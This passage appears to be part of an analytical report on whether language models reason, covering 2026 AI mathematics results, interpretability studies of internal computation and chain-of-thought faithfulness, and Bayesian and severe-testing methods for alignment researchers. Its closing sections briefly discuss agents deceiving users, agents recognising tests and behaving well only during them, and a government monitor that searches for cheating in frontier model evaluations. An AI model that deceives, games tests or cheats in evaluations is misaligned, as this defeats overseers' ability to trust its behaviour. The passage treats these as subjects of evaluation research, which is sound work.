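The day after the October release, Marcus (2026) complained in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* that OpenAI had not explained whether the model wrote each proof in one go or went back and forth with Lean. He wrote that the system might be a step toward AGI or just "a clever leveraging of Lean and synthetic data in a verifiable domain". After the Riemann proof, he compared the system to Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 by brute force and turned out to have little use outside chess.

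If the results came from Lean and brute force, models should fail at hard proofs when no program checks their steps. The unit distance proof counts against this. When Quanta Magazine asked whether Lean had helped, Bubeck replied that "when humans reason, we don't use Lean". *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest headlines*, published on Marcus's own blog in May, treated the absence of Lean as the real technical news, since most existing tools for such problems needed much more elaborate software around the model.

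The October results also suggest that Lean did not approve every step as the model went along, since more than half had no complete Lean proof and a few were wrong. Binder estimates that solving a problem cost about $110 in computation on average and that writing a solution in Lean cost about $940. The first figure is based on only nine problems, but the gap suggests that formalization was a separate and more expensive job.

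The models also used too little computation to find the proofs by brute force, the way a chess program searches through possible moves. Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that each October result took between 1 and 20 million tokens. If a 60-page proof runs to 40,000 tokens, 20 million tokens are enough for 500 drafts. A proof with just two plausible choices at each of 100 steps has 2^100, or about 10^30, possible paths. The model must therefore have some way of picking promising paths, and skeptics and optimists disagree about whether this is reasoning.

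Search probably mattered more in other cases. Binder estimates that the computation for OpenAI's September solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, cost $2.7 million, or about 25,000 times the average. Alpöge and Claude relied heavily on Lean. The companies could measure how much Lean matters by giving one model the same problems with and without it. Marcus should expect the model's success rate to collapse without Lean, and Bubeck should expect little change on problems like unit distance.

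Bubeck's answer covers only what happened while the model worked on the problem. OpenAI may still have used Lean earlier, to produce or mark training examples.

### Were the solutions already out there?

The retrieval explanation has been correct before. In October 2025 OpenAI announced that its model had solved ten Erdős problems, but mathematicians had already published solutions that almost nobody had noticed. When the company released ten further results in August 2026, Miller (2026) objected in *Does the inability to perform simple literature/web searches really reflect "superhuman intelligence"?* that the company had cited earlier work badly. Poor citations make borrowing harder to trace, but they don't show that anyone borrowed a solution.

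Taken strictly, this explanation rules out a correct solution that has no earlier source. Nobody can prove that no source exists, but an unnoticed earlier proof of the Riemann hypothesis is far-fetched. The proof would have to have been collected as training data without other people noticing it, even though the conjecture is the most famous in mathematics.

Another October result is hard to explain as retrieval. It settled whether an algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, if it has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can do this for whole numbers. The obvious way to extend that result was to find a certain kind of formula that picks out the whole numbers among the fractions, but nobody managed to find one. The model's proof doesn't need such a formula, and it relies on two other new theorems from the same release.

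A looser version of the retrieval explanation is that the models recombine known methods, and they often do. The October paper on the zeta function presents its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. The Riemann proof builds on an argument that Stepanov used on a simpler, related problem. Mathematicians mostly work this way too. If "recombining" includes finding a combination that specialists had missed for decades, the retrieval explanation no longer rules out anything a reasoner would do. Skeptics could make it testable again by predicting that specialists who examine 50 randomly chosen October proofs will find the key step of at least half of them in an earlier text.

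### What about the failures?

Something was already known about the model's failure rate when Marcus wrote on 7 October, in a post he said he had dashed off before a flight, "We know nothing about the failure rate." TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, which means it made at least some progress on about 9 percent of them and fully solved about 6 percent. OpenAI had earlier announced a rate of 45 percent, so the figure evidently depends a great deal on which problems the model is given.

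Unreported failures would be more damaging if the models could succeed by luck, as they can on multiple-choice questions. Nobody gets a 60-page proof right by guessing, however many failed attempts go unreported, so the failures don't cast doubt on the proofs that worked. They do show how reliable the models are, and in October the models usually failed on problems of this difficulty.

A skeptic who suspects that the reported successes were heavily selected should expect the models to have a low success rate on a list of problems that outsiders fix before anyone tries them. Binder's top hundred comes fairly close to such a list because it depends on what mathematicians chose to write about, and the models solved 32 percent of it in six months, which is not low. But he compiled the list afterwards, and the companies were free to concentrate on famous problems. For a cleaner test, a panel could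 choose 100 unsolved problems in January 2027, and skeptics and their opponents could write down how many they expect the models to solve that year.

### Mossel's objection

In *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism*, the MIT mathematician Elchanan Mossel (2026) argues that evidence of this kind can't settle the matter while companies keep so much of it secret. Outsiders can't search the training data, so they can't tell whether a discovery is new. They can't repeat an experiment because companies keep updating their models. Without a full transcript, they can't tell what the human supplied. They also can't tell how much the model helped without seeing the failed attempts and knowing what the same researchers would have achieved alone. Mossel concludes that claims of machine reasoning fail Popper's test because they can't be refuted.

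Before accepting that an AI system has made a discovery, Mossel would require its developers to publish the training code, the searchable training data, the model itself and the complete transcript. He considers the data the most important and notes that, for its Granite models, IBM has released everything but the transcripts. The results of 2026 fall well short of this standard. For the unit distance proof, OpenAI released a summary of the chain of thought that two experts had rewritten with the help of another model. In October it released summaries of the model's attempts for only the ten problems whose prompts it published. Alpöge released the Lean files and a short timeline.

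The January 2026 version of Mossel's paper was called *The Refutability Gap* and was mainly about scientific method. By June he had changed the title and recast the choice as one between reasoning and plagiarism. The June version describes how a model could cause unintentional plagiarism by reproducing someone's idea and reporting that it couldn't find the result in the literature, which leads the user to announce it as new. The new framing makes the skeptical position easier to test, because a charge of plagiarism implies that an earlier text exists. But it leaves out a third possibility, that a model combined published methods in a way nobody had published.

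Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that OpenAI was not "making a mystery of it" because it had released the chain of thought. But OpenAI released a rewritten summary, so this is a poor answer to Mossel.

A claim can be refutable even when a company withholds some of the evidence. If somebody found the unit distance proof in a journal from 1990, that would refute the claim that the model discovered it, just as OpenAI's claim about the ten Erdős problems was refuted. Secrecy makes such claims hard to test, which is a serious problem, but it doesn't make them unfalsifiable. The same difficulty applies to critics' claims. If we can't tell whether models reason because the data are closed, we can't tell whether they plagiarize either, yet Mossel writes that models "frequently" present other people's arguments as their own.

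Researchers can also get around some of the secrecy. *But Dumbo could already fly?* argues that a model already in use in May could also find the unit distance result. If so, outsiders can run the experiment and publish it in full. Mossel himself suggests comparing how well models answer questions about old and newly discovered knowledge. Solutions to open problems are an extreme case of new knowledge. They are newer than anything in the training data, so a model that only retrieves should never produce one.

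### Only where a program can check?

The remaining skeptical explanation is that models become good at whatever a program can check, and at little else. As Marcus points out, he predicted in 2024 that methods based on verification would help mathematics more than other fields. Medicine and business have no equivalent to Lean, a program that can check millions of attempted proofs without a human, or to mathlib, its library of proved results. Hundreds or thousands of people wrote mathlib's more than two million lines over several years.

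This "checkable domains only" hypothesis has two versions. In the first, the model needs a program to check its work while it is solving the problem. If Bubeck's account is right, the unit distance proof refutes this version. In the second, the model needs checkable answers only during training. No theorem can count against the second version, because it predicts that models will be good at proving theorems. Theorems don't count much in its favour either, because optimists also expected models to improve early at mathematics, since developers were openly training them on it.

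Some optimists about AI's abilities drew much wider conclusions from the Riemann proof. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Yudkowsky pointed out that people had for decades named solving this problem as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI, and that a week earlier forecasters still expected a solution in 2035. People chose the problem in advance, so nobody can say they picked it because it happened to be easy for AI. Yudkowsky expects the same methods to make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test", including improving AI.

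Marcus and Yudkowsky both expect the gains to depend on whether someone can test the results, but they disagree about how much can be tested. Marcus has in mind contracts and tax returns, which are hard to check automatically, while Yudkowsky is thinking of software and AI research, much of which a computer can score. If computers can score enough of AI research, the skeptics could be right that the gains are limited to testable work and still badly underestimate how large those gains will be.

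An optimist who generalises from theorems to reasoning as a whole must assume that skills learned on checkable problems carry over to work where nobody can check the answers. The mathematical results don't show this. Mathematics also favours machines unusually well because a problem states everything the solver may assume, and nobody changes the requirements partway through, as a patient or customer might. Nor do the results establish Bubeck's stronger claim that the model reasons as a human would, since a correct proof can come from a process very unlike human reasoning.

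One could test the premise inside mathematics, where the models' knowledge and technical skill are no longer in doubt. No program can check whether a conjecture is worth years of effort, whether a definition is the right one, or whether an explanation helps. So far the evidence on such work is mixed. Two days after the Riemann announcement, Marcus had heard of no new concept or technique in the proof. But Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Mathocalypse* of "clever new ideas" in the October papers that could lead to further discoveries once people understand them. Rubinstein wrote a guide to the Riemann proof with help from three AI systems, and on 22 November the 265-page guide still depended on thirteen hypotheses that it didn't prove. Three days later the Lean proof had shrunk by a factor of more than 200.

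De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that the Riemann proof isn't a proof, because by their definition a proof has to be intelligible and give people insight. This definition may describe what mathematicians want, but it can't measure how well Claude reasoned. The files could become a proof next year if somebody came to understand them, without any change in what Claude did.

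In a more useful test, a model and leading mathematicians whom it beats at proving theorems would each propose fifty research questions in the same fields. A panel would judge the questions without knowing who wrote them. If the model's ability is general, its questions should be about as good as the mathematicians'. If the ability extends only to what a program can check, the panel should clearly prefer the mathematicians' questions, and should still prefer them as the next few models get better at proofs.

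## Can evidence from inside the models settle the dispute?

A panel that compares research questions would still see only a model's outputs. Højer, Kambhampati and Bubeck make claims about how models reach their answers, and checking whether the answers are right can't settle those claims by itself. But anyone who runs a language model on their own computers can record every number it computes and change any of them partway through, which neuroscientists can't do with a living brain.

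### Probing, intervention and circuit tracing

A transformer processes each token in a series of layers. Every layer reads a long list of numbers, adds its output to it and passes the result on. The list at a particular layer and token is the model's internal state at that point.

Probing tests whether a model's internal states contain a piece of information. To find out whether a model that plays a board game keeps track of the board, researchers record its states during thousands of games and train a simple program, the probe, to predict from them whether a given square is empty. If the probe succeeds on new games, the states contain that information, but the model may not use it. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, imagine a model that only ever writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its future tokens, even though the model plans nothing. Nagar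 and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, found a real case in models they had trained to play tic-tac-toe. Probes could classify boards with perfect accuracy by whether they could occur in a legal game, but the models chose moves on impossible boards just as they did on legal ones.

Intervention tests whether a model uses the information in its internal state. Researchers erase some of that information, or replace part of the state with the same part from another input, and observe the output. If the output changes in the way the edit would imply, the model was relying on that information.

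Researchers use circuit tracing to try to follow a model's whole computation. Single neurons are hard to interpret because most of them respond to many unrelated things. So researchers train a second set of units, called features, to reproduce what some of the model's neurons compute. Each feature responds to roughly one recognizable thing, such as Texas or words that rhyme with "it". *Circuit Tracing*, from Anthropic, describes how to build a "replacement model" out of these features and diagram how much each one contributed to the next on a single prompt. Because the diagram describes the replacement model, researchers still have to check it by intervening in the original.

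### Board positions and unspoken steps

In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. As Gilestro recounts, probes recovered the positions of the discs from the network's internal states. When Li and colleagues changed discs in those states, the network's predicted moves changed to suit the altered board. Other researchers later recovered chess positions from a network with 50 million weights, and the latitude and longitude of cities from Meta's Llama 2 models.

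These results refute the view that a network trained to predict sequences learns only which symbols tend to follow which. They don't show that the network reasons about the board, because keeping track of a position is a smaller achievement than working out what to do next.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic looked for multi-step reasoning by tracing circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". It could have remembered a similar sentence, or worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas. The traced circuit contained features for Texas between those for Dallas and those for Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and switched on features for California, the model answered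 "Sacramento". They also found a more direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model was using both a shortcut and the two-step route.

One example could be a fluke, but in July 2026 *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reported the same kind of test on 50 questions with an unspoken middle step. For each word in the model's vocabulary, the researchers found a direction in the internal states that on average makes the model more likely to write that word later. They could then replace one word's direction with another's. Asked how many legs "the animal that spins webs" has, the model answered 8. After the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant", it answered 6. When replacements were chosen at random from the same category, the matching answer became the model's top answer in 54 percent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70 percent on the larger Sonnet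 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

Swapping the animals took effect earlier in the network than swapping the numbers, as expected if the model identifies the animal first and then its number of legs. If the direction for "spider" simply contained a little of "8", both swaps should work at the same depth. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the values 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the readout in Opus 4.5 at successively deeper layers.

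The July study also found much processing that bypasses these unspoken words. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its internal states. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it kept writing fluent Spanish. Skeptics are therefore right that much fluent text comes from processing without deliberate steps, but wrong to conclude that all of it does.

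Planning is harder to explain as the continuation of a familiar pattern, because the model has to choose a word before it writes the words leading up to it. Claude 3.5 Haiku followed "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues found features for "rabbit" and "habit" already active at the line break, though they had expected the model to improvise until it reached the rhyme. Suppressing the "rabbit" features changed the words in the middle of the line to suit "habit". When they inserted features for a new target word at the line break in 25 other poems, the model ended the line with that word 70 percent of the time.

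They found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, and results from other models are mixed. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Hanna and Ameisen apply a stricter standard, which requires the planned word to also affect the words before it. By that standard, they found little planning in rhymes by Alibaba's Qwen3 models, though the larger ones rhymed more than half the time. The same models did plan over shorter distances. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model must already represent "accountant" before it can choose "an" over "a". The model with 14 billion weights usually managed this, while the two smallest always wrote "a". Optimists should expect planning to increase with size in this way.

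### Sums without the schoolbook method

Skeptics' best evidence from inside the models comes from arithmetic. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four models, including Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion weights, as they answered problems such as 226 − 68. They found that the models used what they called a "bag of heuristics" rather than a stored table of answers or anything like the method taught in schools. One neuron responded when the answer lay between 150 and 180, and others responded to patterns such as an even first number. Each neuron slightly boosted a range of possible answers, and 158 received the largest total boost. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 percent, were enough to answer the problems correctly, and 91 percent of those neurons fitted a rule that a person could recognize.

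To check that the rules caused the answers, they silenced each rule's neurons in turn. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 percent, on problems where the rule applied, and fell less on other problems. They also mention that other researchers had found many such heuristics in Othello-GPT. So the network that optimists cite for its internal board seems to rely on many small rules.

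Claude 3.5 Haiku adds in a similar way. For 36 + 59, one pathway estimated that the sum was near 92, while another worked out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 must end in 5. Together they gave 95. If the estimate narrows the sum to ten consecutive numbers, say 88 to 97, only one of them ends in 5. A set of rules of thumb that always picks out the right answer is an algorithm, even if it is an unfamiliar one. Llama 3's rules of thumb don't meet that standard, because the model sometimes gets such problems wrong. On those problems, the applicable neurons boosted the correct answer too weakly, even though more of them applied than on the problems it got right.

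Training can also produce a tidy algorithm. Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained a tiny transformer to add on a kind of clock face, where the count returns to zero after the highest number. The network had learned to turn each number into an angle and combine the angles with identities such as

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.

The network first memorized its training examples and only later switched to this method. This refutes the claim that learning from examples can never yield a general procedure. But the network only did this one kind of sum, and Nikankin and colleagues doubt that such results carry over to large models trained on ordinary text. Their own result is also limited, because the models they studied had to answer without a chain of thought and read a number like 226 as a single token, which makes it hard to work digit by digit.

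In October 2026 Nagar and Tan studied what reinforcement learning, the training that produces reasoning models, changes inside a model. They used three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights and chose tic-tac-toe because a computer can work out the best move in every position. Training improved their play considerably. In positions with at least five legal moves, the best model chose an optimal move 63.6 percent of the time, compared with 39.2 percent for random legal play. But the models' internal states mostly reflected information plain from the prompt, such as whose turn it was and how far the game had gone, and only weakly reflected threats and forced moves. When the researchers rotated or reflected a board, the models chose the corresponding move only about 57 percent of the time, though a good player might also vary between equally good moves. The best model's accuracy fell from 73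 to 44 percent when the prompt drew the board in typed characters instead of describing it in words. A skeptic would predict this, but these models are hundreds of times smaller than the leading open ones.

### How far does one circuit reach?

A circuit explains a model's behaviour on the prompts where researchers found it. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are successes. On the other three quarters, the model may use similar circuits that the tools missed, or its computation may be too messy for any diagram to simplify. An optimist who generalizes from the Dallas example to reasoning as a whole is assuming that the tools mostly missed similar circuits.

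Researchers can measure how widely a model reuses a circuit. The feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 was also active when Claude 3.5 Haiku read tables of astronomical measurements. It helped the model predict the year in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which appeared 36 years after 1959. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. Nobody had asked the model to add anything, so it had learned more than how to continue strings like "36 + 59 =".

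The July 2026 study tested reuse on a larger scale. The researchers swapped France for China in the same way in questions about a country's capital, language and continent, then did the equivalent for months, animals and number words. The matching answer came first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. The swap worked best for countries and badly for number words. Either the model handles small numbers by another route or the method is poor at finding them, and the experiment doesn't show which.

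### Dots, swapped traces and idle steps

A reasoning model does much of its work while writing a chain of thought, so skeptics have also tested whether the content of that text matters. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), by researchers at New York University, showed that small transformers could solve certain puzzles if they wrote a row of dots before the answer, but not if they had to answer immediately. They learned to do this only with special training on solutions whose parts could be computed in parallel. When the steps in the training solutions depended on one another, the dots did not help on the longer puzzles. Dots also did not help large commercial models of the time.

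That has changed. Ryan Greenblatt found that having Gemini 3 Pro count to 300 before answering raised its accuracy on questions that chain three facts from 18 to 34 percent. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, found similar gains in DeepSeek V3, which has 671 billion weights, and Kimi K2, which has a trillion. On small systems of equations, dots raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31 to 61 percent and Kimi K2's from 18 to 36 percent. Dots also helped Kimi K2.5, a reasoning model, when the researchers stopped it from writing out its reasoning. The effect therefore extends to some large recent models, but a Qwen model with 480 billion weights gained a little on one task and nothing on addition.

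Brauer and colleagues then examined the internal states at the dots. When they asked the model to add the atomic numbers of two elements, the first number appeared at the early dots, the second at later ones, and the sum just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, both numbers were usually there but the sum was missing. Using another language model to interpret the readouts, they recovered 82 to 94 percent of the hidden intermediate values. They also copied the states at the dots from one question into another. In one set of these trials, the first question's answer typically rose from 96th to 11th among the second question's candidate answers, and it came first in 13 percent of trials.

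A row of dots is as unfaithful as a chain of thought can be, but the model was still working through intermediate values. An unfaithful text therefore shows only that the text is a poor record of whatever produced the answer. The same is true of false explanations. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described carrying the 1. Its circuits had not done that, but it had still added the numbers correctly.

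Dots can't do everything that words can. Written words let each pass build on the results of earlier ones, but a dot is the same whatever the last layer computed. Adding dots lets the model do more calculations in parallel, but the number of layers still limits the longest series of dependent steps. Dots probably couldn't replace the chain of thought behind a 60-page proof.

Kambhampati's group tested the content of the text in another way. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained transformers with about 380 million weights, from scratch, to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. One network learned from 500,000 mazes, each with its solution and a trace, which was a record of the steps taken by a standard search algorithm called A*. Another learned from the same mazes and solutions with the traces shuffled, so that each maze came with the record of a search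 through a different maze. These are the shares of 1,000 new mazes that each network solved, for two ways of generating mazes:

| Training | Mazes without loops | Cave-like mazes with loops |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions only | 10.0% | not given |
| Correct traces | 79.9% | 56.2% |
| Shuffled traces | 83.3% | 89.1% |

The researchers trained separate networks for each kind of maze. Further reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of networks trained on correct traces, but on the cave-like mazes the share of correct solutions that had a valid trace fell from 81 to 43 percent. So a trace can help even when its content has nothing to do with the problem. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that traces may help by giving the model a consistent pattern to fit.

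This result is easy to overinterpret. The researchers shuffled the traces in training, so the second network had learned to write irrelevant text and benefit from it, perhaps as DeepSeek V3 benefits from dots. They did not take a model that relies on its own notes and replace those notes while it was working. They found largely consistent results when they fine-tuned Qwen3 8B, which already knew ordinary language, but that model is also small, and mazes are a narrow test.

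Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, came closer to testing models as people use them. This is the study behind the figure, which Quanta Magazine reported, that between 30 and 60 percent of the steps in a chain of thought have "minimal causal impact". They took a model's own solution to a mathematics problem, slightly altered the numbers in one step, made the model answer immediately, and measured how the probability of its original answer changed. The score for a step is

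½ (|p₁ − p₂| + |p₃ − p₄|),

where p₁ is the probability of the original answer with everything intact and p₂ is the probability after altering the step. The researchers then altered the numbers in all the earlier steps and measured again, with the step intact (p₃) and altered (p₄). If the four probabilities were 0.90, 0.60, 0.40 and 0.30, the score would be 0.20. They called a step "decorative" if it scored 0.005 or less.

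On MATH, a standard set of competition problems, nearly 60 percent of the steps were decorative in Qwen3.6-35B, about 35 percent in Kimi K2.6 and nearly 30 percent in Nemotron3-Super-120B. Deleting the lowest-scoring half of the steps barely reduced accuracy, while deleting high-scoring steps soon ruined it. These were among the better open models, so the result is probably some evidence about closed models too, but outsiders can't check because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't release their models' raw chains of thought.

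A step with a low score may still serve a purpose. If the baker's solution contains "48 − 19 = 29" and then "check: 29 + 19 = 48", altering the check will change nothing as long as the subtraction is right, but a careful person would still write it. Zhao and colleagues partly allowed for this by also scoring each step after putting errors in earlier steps, and they found cases where the model wrote a correct check but still gave the wrong answer. These problems are also fairly easy for such models, which may be able to produce the answer long before they stop writing. The share of steps that don't affect the answer could be much lower on problems that a model can barely solve.

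### What does "approximate retrieval" forbid?

Kambhampati's hypothesis of approximate retrieval would explain most of this. He told Quanta Magazine that approximate retrieval is "somewhere in the middle" between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching. If intermediate tokens only help the model retrieve what it has learned, there was no reason to expect correct traces to work better than shuffled ones, or words always to work better than dots.

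The strict retrieval claim is that a model never computes a value that it hasn't stored. The equations that Brauer and colleagues used test this. If ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, then 3da − 79 is 164, and the intermediate values are 102, 81 and 243. The training data need not have contained the fact that da is 81. Yet the researchers found such intermediate values in DeepSeek V3's internal states. When they copied in the states from a question with a different intermediate value, the model shifted towards the answer that this value would give. So the strict claim is false for that model on that task. The questions about Dallas and spiders are weaker evidence, since a skeptic can describe each as two retrievals in a row.

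Kambhampati's own version is looser, since it allows that a model could retrieve a method it has seen thousands of times, such as substituting one equation into another, and fill in new numbers. He also claims only that models usually don't learn the algorithm, so any particular algorithm researchers find could be an exception. To rule anything out, the hypothesis needs a measure of how far a problem is from the training data. It would then predict that the model's internal steps become unreliable as problems get further from worked examples, even if they get no harder.

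His account of the chain of thought is easier to test, and some evidence already counts against it. He thinks describing the steps before giving a solution is "a much harder task than just guessing the solution", so a model wouldn't really do it. But when Brauer and colleagues let DeepSeek V3 write out its working on the equations, each intermediate value appeared in the model's internal states immediately before the model wrote it down. At least on this task, the text followed the computation quite closely. Accuracy also fell sharply when Zhao and colleagues deleted high-scoring steps, which suggests that some steps do more than prompt recall.

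### Do models reason as people do?

Bubeck's claim that OpenAI's model was "reasoning like a human would" has a similar weakness. His evidence is the model's written chain of thought, which does not necessarily show how it reached its answers. If the claim means that models use the methods people learn at school, the way Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers contradicts it. An optimist can reply that people also estimate, memorize small sums and misdescribe their own thinking. That is true, but if every oddity inside a model has a human counterpart, no finding could count against the claim.

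The claim would rule out some results if Bubeck named a human method and the errors it produces. Someone who adds 36 and 59 in columns and forgets to carry gets 85, and will hardly ever get 105. A system that combines a rough estimate with the correct last digit should make errors of ten in both directions, even when there is nothing to carry. Researchers could count such errors to see which method a model resembles without looking inside it, then check the answer with circuit tracing.

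The July 2026 study makes a more careful comparison between the small set of internal states that a model can put into words and the information that people have conscious access to. It lists what this comparison predicts, for example that these states should matter for flexible reasoning but not for routine tasks. The swaps between Spanish and French showed this pattern. The researchers don't claim that the model has the same architecture as a brain, and they take no position on whether it has experiences. Such a partial likeness supports the view that models reason, but it gives little support to the view that they reason as people do.

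### What would count against each side?

A method should pass a test before its failure to find something inside a model is treated as evidence. Researchers could build small networks, some that follow a known algorithm and others that rely on known shortcuts, then see whether colleagues who don't know which is which can use the method to tell them apart.

Two findings from a method that passes would count clearly against skeptics. For the first, researchers would invent a system of rules after a model's training has ended, explain it in the prompt, and swap the unspoken intermediate values as the July study did. If the model gave the answer matching the swapped values as often as it does on familiar material of equal difficulty, retrieval would be a poor explanation. The second requires a model with open training data. Researchers would remove every worked example of some problem-solving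 method, retrain the model, and check whether a circuit for that method still forms and works on new problems.

Optimists would have a weak case if the internal steps did not appear in more kinds of problems as models improved. Suppose test scores rise over the next three generations, but swapping intermediate values still changes answers as predicted only for familiar topics such as countries and animals, while answers to unfamiliar problems depend on scattered rules tied to the wording. The higher scores would then have come from a larger collection of heuristics.

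A further finding would count against Bubeck in particular. Suppose researchers stopped a leading model partway through a hard proof, replaced its notes so far with notes of the same length from an unrelated proof, and let it continue. A mathematician would be lost after such a swap. If the model finished the proof as often as it does with its own notes, without first rebuilding the missing steps, it could not have been using its notes as a person does.

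## How should alignment researchers update?

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems do what people intend. They have to choose what to build, test and warn about before anyone has run the experiments that would settle how the models work, so they need a way to judge how far each new result should change their minds. Bayes's rule, written for odds, gives one. For the optimists' position O, the skeptics' position S and a result E,

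P(O | E) / P(S | E) = P(O) / P(S) × P(E | O) / P(E | S).

The odds after the result are the odds before it, multiplied by a factor that compares how probable each position had made the result.

The rule also shows why a claim that allows every outcome gains little from any of them, since the probabilities it assigns must add up to 1. If a test has ten possible results and the claim assigns 10 percent to each, a rival that assigned 60 percent to the actual result gains on it by a factor of 6. The vague claim gains on a rival only when the rival put most of its probability on other results and assigned less than 10 percent to the actual one, for example 2 percent.

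### The price of an exception

Suppose optimists gave a model a 40 percent chance of solving a famous problem by a certain date, and skeptics gave it 5 percent. If the model solves it in time, the odds shift towards the optimists by a factor of 40 / 5 = 8, and someone who started at 50 percent should now be about 89 percent confident that the optimists are right.

A skeptic may reply that models do well as an exception where a program can check their answers during training. Suppose the skeptic would have called this exception 20 percent likely beforehand, and the event had a 30 percent chance if the exception held. The skeptics' overall chance was then

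0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.10,

and the factor falls from 8 to 4. The word "beforehand" matters a great deal here. Someone who thinks of the exception after the event may feel that it was 90 percent likely all along. With that figure the factor is only about 1.5, and a serious failure has almost vanished. A dated statement, such as Marcus's 2024 prediction about verification, guards against this.

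The exception then needs its own test. It now accounts for 0.06 of the skeptics' 0.10, so a skeptic should believe it with 60 percent confidence and expect what follows from it. Suppose it implies, with 90 percent probability, that models will stay much worse at work that no program can check than at work a program can check. Skeptics who don't accept the exception give this 50 percent, and optimists give it 30 percent. The combined factor in the optimists' favour then drops from 4 to about 1.6 if the gap stays wide, and rises to about 11 if it closes.

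Researchers should also avoid treating related successes as independent evidence. Three surprises worth a factor of 8 each would multiply to 512 if they were independent. But after the first one, a skeptic should expect more successes of the same kind. If skeptics then give the second and third successes 80 percent each, and optimists give them 90 percent, each adds a factor of only 1.125 and the total is about 10. Almost all of the 372 open problems in OpenAI's October release came from one system, so they amount to far fewer than 372 separate pieces of evidence. Skeptics should apply the same discount to GPT-4's failures with base 9, rare ciphers and reversed lists, because they also came from a single model.

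### Which assumption should take the blame?

Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, argued that after a failed prediction, probabilities can tell scientists how much to lower their confidence in each of the assumptions behind it. Suppose an optimist is 70 percent sure that a model can plan and, independently, 60 percent sure that the instructions for a planning test were clear. The model fails. These are the illustrative chances of failure in each case:

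| | Instructions clear | Instructions unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Model can plan | 5% | 60% |
| Model cannot plan | 60% | 80% |

After the failure, the optimist's confidence in the model's ability should fall from 70 to 48 percent, and confidence that the instructions were clear should fall from 60 to 33 percent. Blaming the prompt is therefore partly justified, but an optimist who blames it must also check it. If outside readers find the instructions clear, confidence in the model's ability should drop to 16 percent. If they find the instructions confusing, it should rise to 64 percent.

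### Severe tests

A claim can be probable even if nobody has tried hard to find out whether it is false. The philosopher Deborah Mayo bases her account of evidence on this difference between a probable claim and a well-tested one. In *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing*, Mayo (2018) counts a claim as severely tested to the extent that it has passed a test that probably would have found its flaws, if it had any. As a minimum requirement, Mayo (2024) says in a later seminar that we have no evidence for a claim if "little if anything has been done" that would have exposed a flaw in it.

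Suppose an evaluator wants to claim that an agent deceives its users in fewer than 1 percent of tasks, and the agent behaves well in 100 test runs. If the true rate were 1 percent, the agent would still pass 100 independent runs with probability 0.99^100, or about 37 percent, so the test had only a 63 percent chance of catching the problem. The same runs give good support to the weaker claim that the rate is below 3 percent, because they would have had a 95 percent chance of catching a rate of 3 percent. To support a rate below 0.1 percent equally well, the evaluator would need about 3,000 clean runs. An agent that recognizes tests and behaves well only during them would pass any number of them, so those tests would have almost no severity for a claim about its behaviour in real use.

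Evaluators can measure how much a test misses. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a language model to search the records of other models' work for cheating. Its staff tested this monitor on cases of cheating they had already found by hand. Because the monitor can miss cases, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* presents its counts of cheating as lower bounds.

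*Appraising and Amending Theories* (2025) summarizes a 1990 paper of the same name by the psychologist Paul Meehl, who admired Lakatos. Meehl argued that scientists may defend a theory after a failed prediction when the theory has previously made precise and unexpected predictions that came true. Such a success would be a "damn strange coincidence" if the theory had nothing right about it. *The Meehlian Corroboration-Verisimilitude Theory of Science* quotes his comparison of the resulting credit to "money in the bank". Popper had valued the 1919 tests of Einstein's theory of gravity for a similar reason. *Heads I win, tails you lose?*, a post on Mayo's blog, includes a passage in which he admired "the risk involved in a prediction of this kind".

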